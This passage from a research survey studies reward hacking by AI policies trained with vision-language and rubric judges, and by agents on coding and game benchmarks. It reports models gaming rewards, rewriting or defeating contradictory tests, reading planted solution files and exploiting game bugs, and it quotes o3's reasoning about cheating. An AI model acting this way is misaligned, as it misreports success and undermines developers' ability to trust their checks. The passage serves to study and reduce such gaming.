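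The appearance of the simulation mattered as much as the wording. With the original graphics, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. The robot never knelt successfully with three smaller versions of CLIP, but did so every time with the largest. Yet the reward's agreement with human labels had improved smoothly with size, so a developer could not have used that agreement to predict which version would be good enough to train with.

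### Larger models and more cameras

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned CLIP's similarity into a yes-or-no reward by comparing the stated goal with other goals the agent might have had:

p = exp(similarity to the stated goal / τ) / sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all the goals.

The agent gets a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold, and the episode then ends. τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. If an Android phone's screen has a similarity of 0.30 to the stated goal and 0.28 to the only other goal, then τ = 0.01 gives p = 0.88. Similarities of 0.12 and 0.10 would also give 0.88, so an image that resembles neither goal can still earn the reward.

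The researchers trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a phone. Increasing the vision-language model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded episodes, and agents trained with that reward did better by the simulator's own measure. Wording also had a large effect. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions describe pictures and are seldom commands.

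The reward from CLIP differed systematically from the true reward, but both rose together, and Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Ending the episode at the first reward may have helped, because the agent couldn't collect the same false reward repeatedly. The agent might still have found an exploit in a longer run.

A single camera creates errors that a larger model can't fix. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) had a vision-language model search 2.5 million humanoid poses for the best match to each of 256 descriptions. Some of the chosen poses looked right only from the front. For "holding a blue box", the robot's hands seemed to touch the box, but a side view showed the box well away from them. In a yoga pose, the body hid a misplaced leg. A boxing stance looked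 convincing although the robot was about to fall.

The researchers then chose poses by their average score from three cameras. These poses scored 0.615 from the front and 0.610 from the left, while poses chosen using only the front camera scored 0.626 and 0.584. All the poses came from a search through a fixed collection, so no policy had learned to exploit the camera. But the search shows that some poses score well from the front and worse from the side, and a policy could learn to exploit the camera only if such poses exist.

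### Rewards for falling off a cliff

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies longer tasks, in which an agent follows a written walkthrough one instruction at a time. The game itself gives very few points, so a vision-language model provides extra rewards by comparing the agent's behaviour with the current instruction. In the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave the room, the model also rewarded it for falling off cliffs.

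Similarity is a poor test of success in such tasks because it depends heavily on shared words and objects. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are similar sentences with very different outcomes. Given "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", the judge may reward an agent that only picks up the tool. It may also give a high score when events happen in the wrong order. The researchers joined pairs of recordings and their instructions, then swapped the order or removed half of either the joined recording or the joined instruction, and the judge still gave the mismatched pairs high scores.

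The table compares agents trained with different extra rewards. The exploration reward needs no instructions, and agents receive it for reaching unfamiliar situations. Minigrid is a set of navigation tasks, and Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
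| Judge | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Judge and exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Repaired judge | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Repaired judge and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Adding the unrepaired judge's rewards gave worse results than adding no extra reward in all three games. Huang and colleagues blame false positives (rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction) more than false negatives (missing rewards for behaviour that does). They compared the two errors by building artificial judges from the simulator's records. One omitted some of the correct rewards, and the other gave every correct reward but added small false ones at scattered places on the map. The false rewards hurt more, but the comparison is uneven because false rewards over 10% of a map can outnumber missing rewards at 10% of the subgoals.

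The repair, BiMI, pays out only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that the judge detects too often:

reward = max(1 − frequency, 0) if the similarity passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

If the judge detects ladder climbing 30% of the time, each detected climb earns only 0.7. This discount removed most of the reward for falling off cliffs. The paper measures the repaired judge's headline gains against the faulty one, which is a low standard. Compared with the exploration reward, the repaired judge clearly improves results in Montezuma's Revenge, adds little in Minigrid and makes results worse in Crafter. A different judge, which compared changes in the scene with the instruction, produced the same pattern.

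Early on, between 20% and 50% of the rewards from AGILE's discriminator were also false positives, and Bahdanau and colleagues think these may have helped the policy get started. The two results are compatible because AGILE's discriminator kept learning from the policy's failures, so most of its false rewards disappeared, whereas the judge in the video games did not change during training. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks with long sequences of steps, where an early false reward can keep an agent from reaching the later steps. They left ambiguous instructions to future work.

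### A robot that collects reward without finishing

Newer vision-language models can still reward failed attempts, even though they can answer questions about a video and so should be better judges than CLIP. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a task description and videos of a simulated robot arm, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. In one task, the robot had to pick up a nut and fit it in place. The judge's rewards rose throughout training, but the simulator recorded no successes. The judge often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the object.

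Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins. It needs a few recordings of the task done correctly, three for the simulated tasks, with a label for the moment of success. The researchers cut each recording off at every possible point, which gives many clips of unfinished work and some of finished work. Another vision-language model reads the current instruction, sees some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it increases

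score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

For a task of moving a can, the judge given the original wording accepted 26.1% of the clips in which the task was unfinished and all of those in which it was finished. With the best new wording, it accepted none of the unfinished attempts but only 68.8% of the finished ones. The new wording scores 1.007 and the original 0.749. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.000, almost as much as the best wording, so the researchers repeat the search ten times and keep the best result.

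With the new wording, the judge is 68.8 percentage points more likely to accept a finished clip than an unfinished one, down from 73.9 with the original wording. But the original judge's false positives clustered at the moment after the robot had lifted the object, and a policy can learn to reach that moment every time.

In simulated tasks, policies trained with the new instructions succeeded up to 40% more often than those trained with other judges, though usually less often than policies trained on the simulator's success check. With the new instruction, a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written success test. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

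The error rate of zero comes from the same recordings that the system used to choose the wording. Those recordings show only unfinished stages of correct work, with none of the odd failures that a policy might discover, such as knocking the can over near the target. Some of the new instructions also describe the scene incorrectly. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because it looked red to the judge when it was next to the robot's gripper. An instruction tuned in this way can improve the reward and still mislead a person who reads it.

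### Robot reward models in 2026

Robotics researchers now use vision-language models as judges in several ways. Some prompt an existing model, as in the test with the nut. Others train a model on robot videos. Gumbsch and colleagues describe two such systems: RoboReward, which rates a video from 1 to 5, and Robo-Dopamine, which also scores progress. A third approach, GVL, uses a model without this training to estimate how complete the task is in each frame of a video. The frames are shuffled so that the model can't infer progress from their order.

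In four simulated tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies with RoboReward, GVL, the plain prompt, and an older method that compares videos as vectors. GVL and the plain prompt led to some success, though well below that of the simulator's own reward, and the other two produced hardly any successful policies. Even the simulator's reward produced a peak success rate of only about 60% to 80%, so the tasks were hard.

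This test of rival methods comes from the paper that proposed Demo2Reward. Each judge also gave its reward only at the end of an attempt, which may not suit a model designed to measure progress. Still, RoboReward did no better here than the plain prompt, though both used Qwen3-VL-8B and RoboReward had extra training on robots, so specialised training evidently doesn't guarantee a reward that a policy can safely optimise.

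### Images that name what they should show

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) trained an image generator to follow prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward measured how well the description covered the prompt. The images came to match the prompts much more closely, but they also became more like cartoons, which the prompts didn't request. The researchers suggest that animals doing human activities mostly appear as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily. Image generators can also exploit a judge's ability to read.

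When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add writing that loosely resembled the number. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA apparently relied on the writing, although counting the turtles would show that the image was wrong. The reward formula makes such errors easier to exploit because it checks whether the description covers everything in the prompt but penalizes additions only slightly, much like a rubric made up of presence-based criteria.

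Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for reward gaming in models that answer questions about images, in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. In their main task, the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with three automatic rewards, and a much larger model then judged how many answers gamed the reward.

| Training reward | Clear-cut cases | Ambiguous cases |
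|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer, favouring refusals | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Also keywords from a correct answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Also keywords for what the image shows | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Checking for a correct answer reduced gaming, but adding a keyword check for visual evidence increased it again, because a model can pass this check by mentioning objects it hasn't seen. In a separate task about charts, a vision-language judge that checked the meaning of the evidence reduced gaming. The two results are hard to compare because both the task and the checker changed.

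Gaming was more common in ambiguous cases under all three rewards. The ambiguity was about whether a question was risky, while the reward's rules stayed the same. The larger model that identified gaming belongs to the same family as the trained models, and Yao and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for human judgment, so these figures are weaker evidence than a count of turtles.

### What carries over to text

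The robot judge that rewarded picking up the nut had the same flaw as the text judges that gave partial credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Both let the policy earn the reward at an easier, earlier stage. Truncating correct work to create failed examples also works for text, as in Zhao and colleagues' training data. A developer could test a judge of patient letters this way by removing the request for a second scan from good letters and checking that the judge no longer gives them the credit.

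Examples could clarify an ambiguous criterion, as they clarified the meaning of "above" in AGILE. A doctor who wants a "reassuring" letter could attach one that mentions the nodule gently, marked as meeting the criterion, and a cheerful one that leaves it out, marked as failing. A modern language model should need far fewer examples than AGILE did, since it has already learned the word. The gain may still be modest, as it was when Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge examples of graded exam answers.

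A strict judge is riskier for text than for robots, because missed successes can change the style of an answer as well as slow learning. A robot that gets no reward for some of its successes can keep practising the same movement and still put the can in the right place. If a text judge accepts only the exact phrase "in six months", the policy will learn to write that instead of "in March", which does no harm. But if the judge rejects every gentle way of mentioning the nodule, the policy will learn to be blunt.

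A text judge can lack necessary information, much as a front view can't show how far away the box is. A judge given only the letter can't be used to check whether the nodule measured 6 millimetres or 16. Adding the radiologist's report would supply the missing information, but adding more judges with access only to the letter would not.

Most writing has nothing like the simulator's record of success, so a developer has to rely on human ratings or on a reference judge, which may share the training judge's mistakes.

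## Experiments that vary how clearly the goal is stated

A policy that earns its reward in an unwanted way may have misinterpreted the goal, or it may have interpreted the goal correctly and optimized the score anyway. Clearer wording should help with a misinterpretation, but in the second case developers have to fix the scoring. Researchers can try to tell the two cases apart by changing the goal's wording and the scoring one at a time.

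### Two answers, each better in a different context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that two people comparing the same pair of answers may agree only about 65% of the time, and they attribute much of this disagreement to missing context. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

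A judge can guess the wrong context, or it can misjudge the answers even with the right one. Pitis and colleagues prove that these two errors together limit the total:

total error ≤ error given the right context + change in the judge's estimate from using the wrong context.

The judge estimates the gap in value between two answers. Suppose a doctor asks for a "reassuring" letter, meaning one with a calm tone, and values a gentle, complete letter 3 points above a cheerful one that omits the patient's nodule. With the right context, the judge puts the gap at 2 points, an error of 1. If it interprets "reassuring" as good news, it rates the cheerful letter 2 points higher instead. The total error is then 5 points, 4 of which come from the misreading.

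To test whether judges use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 comparisons. Each has two answers to the same request and a context, which is either a one-sentence criterion or a scenario describing the user's situation. In one comparison, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one answer covers nutrition and history while the other covers economics. Each comparison has a counterpart with the same two answers and a context that reverses the preference, so a judge that ignores the context should choose correctly about half the time.

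| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral RM after training with contexts | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 comparisons) | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Every judge did better when given a criterion than when given a scenario from which it had to infer what the user would value. This design also has a separate answer key for each stated standard, which Yu and colleagues' test of principles lacked.

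The researchers deliberately made the comparisons easy to judge once the context was known, and the same model wrote the contexts and the answers. A more cautious estimate comes from a separate dataset that pairs answers written for different system prompts, where the specially trained judge scored 78.7% and the model it was trained from scored 67.9%.

Some judges also ignored contexts that conflicted with their usual preferences. When the prompt said to rate poor responses higher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the original preferences on 86.5% of one dataset, compared with 88.3% without the instruction. But GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 30.9%.

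Examples can supply context that nobody has written down, as AGILE's examples showed what "above" meant. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the comparisons as five invented users would, then tried to infer each user's profile from some of those choices. The trained judge matched 52.8% of the users' preferences with no profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the real profile. A developer could use a doctor's past choices between letters in the same way, although real users' preferences may be less consistent than those of invented users.

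### Instructions that don't say which actions are allowed

A prompt can leave open how a policy may reach its goal. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. It combines text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret word, with a simulated file system. The prompt explains the game and tells the model that it can use the files, but not which files it may read or change.

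The researchers planted opportunities to cheat and wrote programs to detect when models used them, so the results don't depend on a judge. They tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three games each. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used the planted opportunity at least once.

| Planted opportunity | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
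| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| File that inserts text into the opponent's prompt | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

Some of these actions are more ambiguous than others. A model that opens a solution file may be exploring files the prompt said it could use, but the program counts any reading of that file as a hack. By contrast, a model that uses a bug to put a large disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle breaks a rule of the game.

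In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the prompt's wording for five models on three games. The first version told the model only to win, the second also told it to follow the rules, and the third forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Hacking became less common with each version but didn't disappear. Since the games and the opportunities to hack stayed the same, the change in wording caused the drop. The hacking that remained under the third version is harder to attribute to a misreading, although a model could still think that opening a file doesn't count as a hack.

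Roth and colleagues argue that much of the hacking is deliberate, partly because models that hacked once almost always did so again in later games. But a model that treated file access as permitted would also use it repeatedly. Hacking was also more common on harder games. This too could be deliberate cheating, or the models could have treated file access as a permitted hint and saved it until they needed it.

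The models' written reasoning is more informative. In a Tower of Hanoi game, o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily," which is good evidence against a misreading. In a Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided in its reasoning not to use a bug that would have revealed the word, because using it would break the rules, and then turned to finding out where the word was stored. This fits a reading of the rules as covering the moves of the game but not the files. These examples were selected, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

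### Tests that contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of the doubt about what counts as cheating by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, if the description says a function should return 2 for a certain input, a test might require 3. A program that passes must therefore violate the description, so the pass rate measures cheating directly.

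The researchers tried four prompts on 103 short programming problems, each with two tests that contradicted each other. All four prompts told the model to follow the description and not to modify the tests:

- **A** also told it to pass all the tests.
- **B** left out that demand.
- **C** told it to report flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them.
- **D** told it to stop and report such tests, and not to write code just to pass them.

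GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under prompts A and B. Under prompt D, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original problems.

Prompt A asks for two incompatible things, so a model that passes the tests has followed half of its instructions. Removing the demand to pass the tests didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the model still saw them and learned which ones it had failed. Prompt B doesn't say how important the tests are, and a programmer might reasonably assume that they matter. We would expect the large drop under prompt D if GPT-5 had been resolving this conflict in favour of the tests. But D also tells the model what to do about the conflict, so we can't attribute the whole drop to a clearer goal.

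Clearer wording reduced cheating much less on larger tasks, which involve repairing real software across many files. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of these under a loose prompt similar to B and on 54% under a strict one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 55% and 50%.

The strict prompt told models to stop if they found a faulty test, but the set-up may have undermined it by continuing to report failures and requiring models to keep going for a fixed number of turns. When models could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Ending the task also leaves fewer chances to cheat, but the result suggests that telling a model to report a problem works better when it has a way to do so.

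Some of the methods are hard to explain as misreadings of the task description. GPT-5 wrote one program that could pass two contradictory tests because it returned a special object that counted as equal to any text. Other cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one solution as preserving "backward compatibility", although the solution defeated the purpose of the repair. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

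### A check that accepts less than the task requires

Both benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show whether training on a flawed reward caused the behaviour. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on the same instructions but with different checks.

Each task describes several trains, and the goal is to find a short general rule for which ones are eastbound, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The researchers use two checks, which they call extensional and isomorphic. The extensional check tests only whether the answer classifies the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound". The isomorphic check first renames the trains and cars, after which the rule about red cars still works but the list fails.

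The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the extensional check and the other with the isomorphic check. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its extensional score kept climbing while its isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap.

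This comparison comes closer to separating the two explanations than the prompt experiments do. For the first 250 steps, the answers that earned rewards were mostly real rules, so the policy hadn't misread the instruction from the start. The instruction never changed, and only the policy whose reward accepted lists learned to write them. However, the experiment had only one run per check, and it can't show whether the trained policy would still classify a list as the wrong kind of answer.

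The researchers also counted shortcuts, meaning answers that passed only the extensional check, in existing models:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Real rules on the easiest tasks | Real rules on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 99% | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 81% | 2% |
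| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 95% | 1% |

Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have a weaker grasp of the objective. But GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 99% of the easiest tasks and took no shortcuts on them, so it could follow the instruction. It took 184 shortcuts on the 250 hardest tasks, where real rules were difficult to find. Some answers also disguised a list of trains as a rule.

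The paper describes shortcuts as specific to models trained with automatically checked rewards. The table only partly supports this. OLMo-3 32B had such training and took no shortcuts, though OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took some. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

A model's earlier training can affect whether it cheats as much as the task and the grading method do. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and a test file they could rewrite. Training rewarded passing the test, while the researchers separately checked whether the solution was correct. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from this reward. The researchers then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these models then cheated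 on more than 96% of the final puzzles. Some models stopped producing correct solutions after they had learned to do so, which is hard to explain as a misreading of the puzzle.

### Rewording the instruction to match a flawed reward

Developers can also remove the conflict between the goal and the reward by requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leaving that request out of the prompt used after training. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles the relabelling of missed targets in *Hindsight Experience Replay*.

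In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models to imitate flawed examples. In one experiment, every example program passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. When later given ordinary prompts, these models cheated less and wrote more correct programs than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a certain programming language, worked much less well, so changing the prompt alone doesn't explain the result.

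Small differences in wording had large effects. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, but developers have to know what behaviour to ask for.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, so a prompt that requests cheating can also make it cheat sooner. Wichers and colleagues outline a way to avoid this, in which the policy answers the ordinary prompt but is trained as if it had answered the one that requests cheating. Using different prompts for sampling and training is called recontextualisation.

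In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used the simpler method, keeping the altered prompt throughout. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on problems derived from ImpossibleBench, with hints in the prompts about how to cheat. Without inoculation, the policies that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. With a statement in the prompt that cheating was acceptable, the policies still learned to cheat, but they behaved about as well in these scenarios as policies that never learned to cheat.

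The policy still followed the score under the altered instruction, but the instruction changed what else the policy learned from doing so. If the wording had not influenced training, the two groups should have behaved alike. The researchers note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also cites a later study in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

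Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same idea before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model then described cheating more favourably, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that hadn't seen the documents. A model's descriptions of a goal may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from pursuing that goal, which is a reason for caution about using models' explanations to judge whether they understood a task.

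Inoculated models may also still show the unwanted behaviour under some prompts. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way on insecure code rarely misbehaved by default but often did when told "You are evil". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found misbehaviour even under some harmless system prompts.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an alternative in which the policy is told in the prompt how its answer will be evaluated. The policy is meant to learn how its behaviour should change under a stricter evaluation. The method has had only two small tests so far.

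### Rewards for asking what the user meant

When an instruction is ambiguous, a policy could ask about it before answering. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) found that the language models of the time rarely asked and gave wrong answers instead. Prompting a model to look for ambiguity and ask about it made its final answers more accurate. To test this without human users, the researchers gave a second model the missing information and had it reply as the user would.

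Several groups have trained models to ask better questions. A reward for every question would encourage needless ones, so they tried to reward or select questions by how useful the answers would be:

- *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) used reinforcement learning on questions about social and moral situations, and rewarded a question according to how far its possible answers diverged. For the patient's letter, "Should it mention the nodule?" would probably do well under such a reward, because yes and no lead to very different letters.
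- Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CLARINET*, trained a model to help people find books by asking the question that would move the intended book furthest up the list of results. It was 17% more successful than standard ways of choosing questions and 39% more successful than prompted language models, in relative terms.
- *SpeakRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to assistants that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant, using 25,000 artificial conversations that include ambiguous requests.

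These methods address missing information. They give a policy no reason to ask if it already knows what the user wants and can earn more reward by doing something else. In ImpossibleBench, for instance, the description already specified what the program should do, and having a way to report the conflict helped GPT-5 and o3.

### Ambiguity in a rubric

None of these experiments trained policies on a clear and an ambiguous version of the same rubric with the same judge. Han and Kim rewrote disputed clauses in rubrics but measured only the judges' verdicts. Dai and colleagues repaired rubrics used in training, but they both clarified existing criteria and added missing ones, so their results don't separate the effect of clearer wording from the effect of the added criteria.

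The results from games and programming also don't transfer directly to rubric grading, because in those experiments the policy reads the ambiguous text and a program supplies the score. With a rubric, the judge reads the text and the policy often never sees it, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs. The policy can then learn from the judge's misreading of the rubric, even if its own prompt is clear.

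## Training trials of ways to reduce gaming

If a policy begins to game its rubric, the developer can switch to a stronger training judge, stop training earlier, rebuild the rubric from strong answers or change the policy's instructions. Researchers have also tried keeping the same judge but removing, reweighting or adding criteria.

### Removing criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same habits at every step. If a judge accepts any answer with a tidy bulleted summary as "well organised", the policy can earn those points on every prompt with that criterion. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* tests leaving out a random part of the rubric each time.

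The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts and 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. None of these prompts were in the training set, and each had its own rubric.

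In the untreated medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the untreated policies' answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer reached the length limit.

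With dropout, the system removes about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and calculates

reward = weight of kept criteria met / weight of all kept criteria.

It draws a new subset at each step, but all answers to one prompt within a step share the same subset, because different subsets could give a worse answer the higher score. The lung-scan rubric gives 5 points for mentioning the spot, 3 for the second scan, 2 for "usually harmless" and 2 for not promising that the spot isn't cancer. Letter A misses only the "usually harmless" points and letter C also misses the second scan, so A should never score below C. But if the system graded A without the criterion for mentioning the spot and C without the one for the second scan, A would earn 5 points out of 7 (0.71) and C would earn 7 out of 9 (0.78), so GRPO would favour C.

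Dropout makes some rewards noisier than others without changing which answers the rubric favours on average. Suppose two answers each lead the group average by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. The first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. This noise should slow general improvement less than it slows the learning of a trick that satisfies only one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

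The remedy is therefore aimed mainly at judge error and vague criteria that a template can satisfy, and it can't correct a bad weight. Letter B, which adds the sentence about harmless spots and the false promise, tied with letter A under the full rubric. Removing one of the four criteria at random puts A ahead a quarter of the time, puts B ahead a quarter of the time, and leaves them tied otherwise, so B still scores as well as A on average despite the false promise.

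### How much dropout helped

The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies. "Wrong credit" is the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the reference judge rejected.

| Measure | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, highest score | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Medical, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
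| Medical, wrong credit over the same steps | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science, highest score | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, wrong credit over the same steps | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Late in training, dropout improved the score by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The advantage persisted when the researchers extended the runs to two full passes through the data, but scores still declined from their peaks. In science, the policy trained without dropout had lost 21.5 points by step 600 and the policy with 50% dropout had lost 16.4, so dropout prevented only about a quarter of the loss. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, while both dropout runs ended near 53%, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

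Nearly all of these figures come from single runs. The researchers repeated 50% dropout only for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and its late scores were 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The paper's largest medical gain, 3 points, comes from the first run, and the second run showed no gain. The 2-point medical gain for the larger model could therefore be chance. The science result is stronger, because both dropout rates raised scores at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

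Removing too much of the rubric seems to lower scores. In medicine, a dropout rate of 60% gave a late score of 27.7%, slightly below the untreated run, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

### Near-duplicate criteria

Randomly removing criteria works less well when several of them reward the same thing. One medical rubric covers nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury in small children. Four of its criteria concern the anatomy that makes older children less prone to the injury, and one of the four requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, all four are removed only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards a stock explanation.

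Block dropout keeps or drops criteria with similar wording as a group. The researchers formed these groups before training. The reported late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout for all three model sizes in both subjects. The largest difference again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where the researchers compared the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

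### Giving informative criteria more weight

POW3R, a method from earlier in 2026, changes the weights of criteria instead of removing any. It gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, because a criterion that every answer meets or every answer fails gives GRPO no training signal.

In the *Rubric Dropout* trial, POW3R did slightly worse than the untreated medical run, with a late score of 27.0% and the highest rate of wrong credit, 42.2%. The researchers plausibly suggest that a criterion gains weight while a policy is learning to exploit it, because some answers use the trick and others don't. But this was one run of a simplified version that recalculated the weights from each group alone, while the original smooths them over repeated visits to a prompt. The 1.2-point difference is also smaller than the difference between the two repeated dropout runs, so this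 is weak evidence against reweighting.

### Criteria drawn from comparing answers

Dropout and reweighting can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) tried to repair underspecified rubrics by looking for such faults in the policy's answers during training.

For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight of the policy's answers with eight from an earlier version, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It is also instructed to look for signs of gaming. Another call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written ones for that step.

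One of the paper's examples is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks whether or not it adds an accurate but irrelevant chemical detail. Comparing the two versions side by side makes the padding easier to notice.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert science and mathematics prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the training judge. The first three columns below cover the policies trained on general prompts, and the last covers those trained on expert prompts. For the first column, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not see the rubric, compared each policy with the starting model.

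| Training reward | Win rate over starting model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubric | 62.2% | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 59.1% | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 64.9% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
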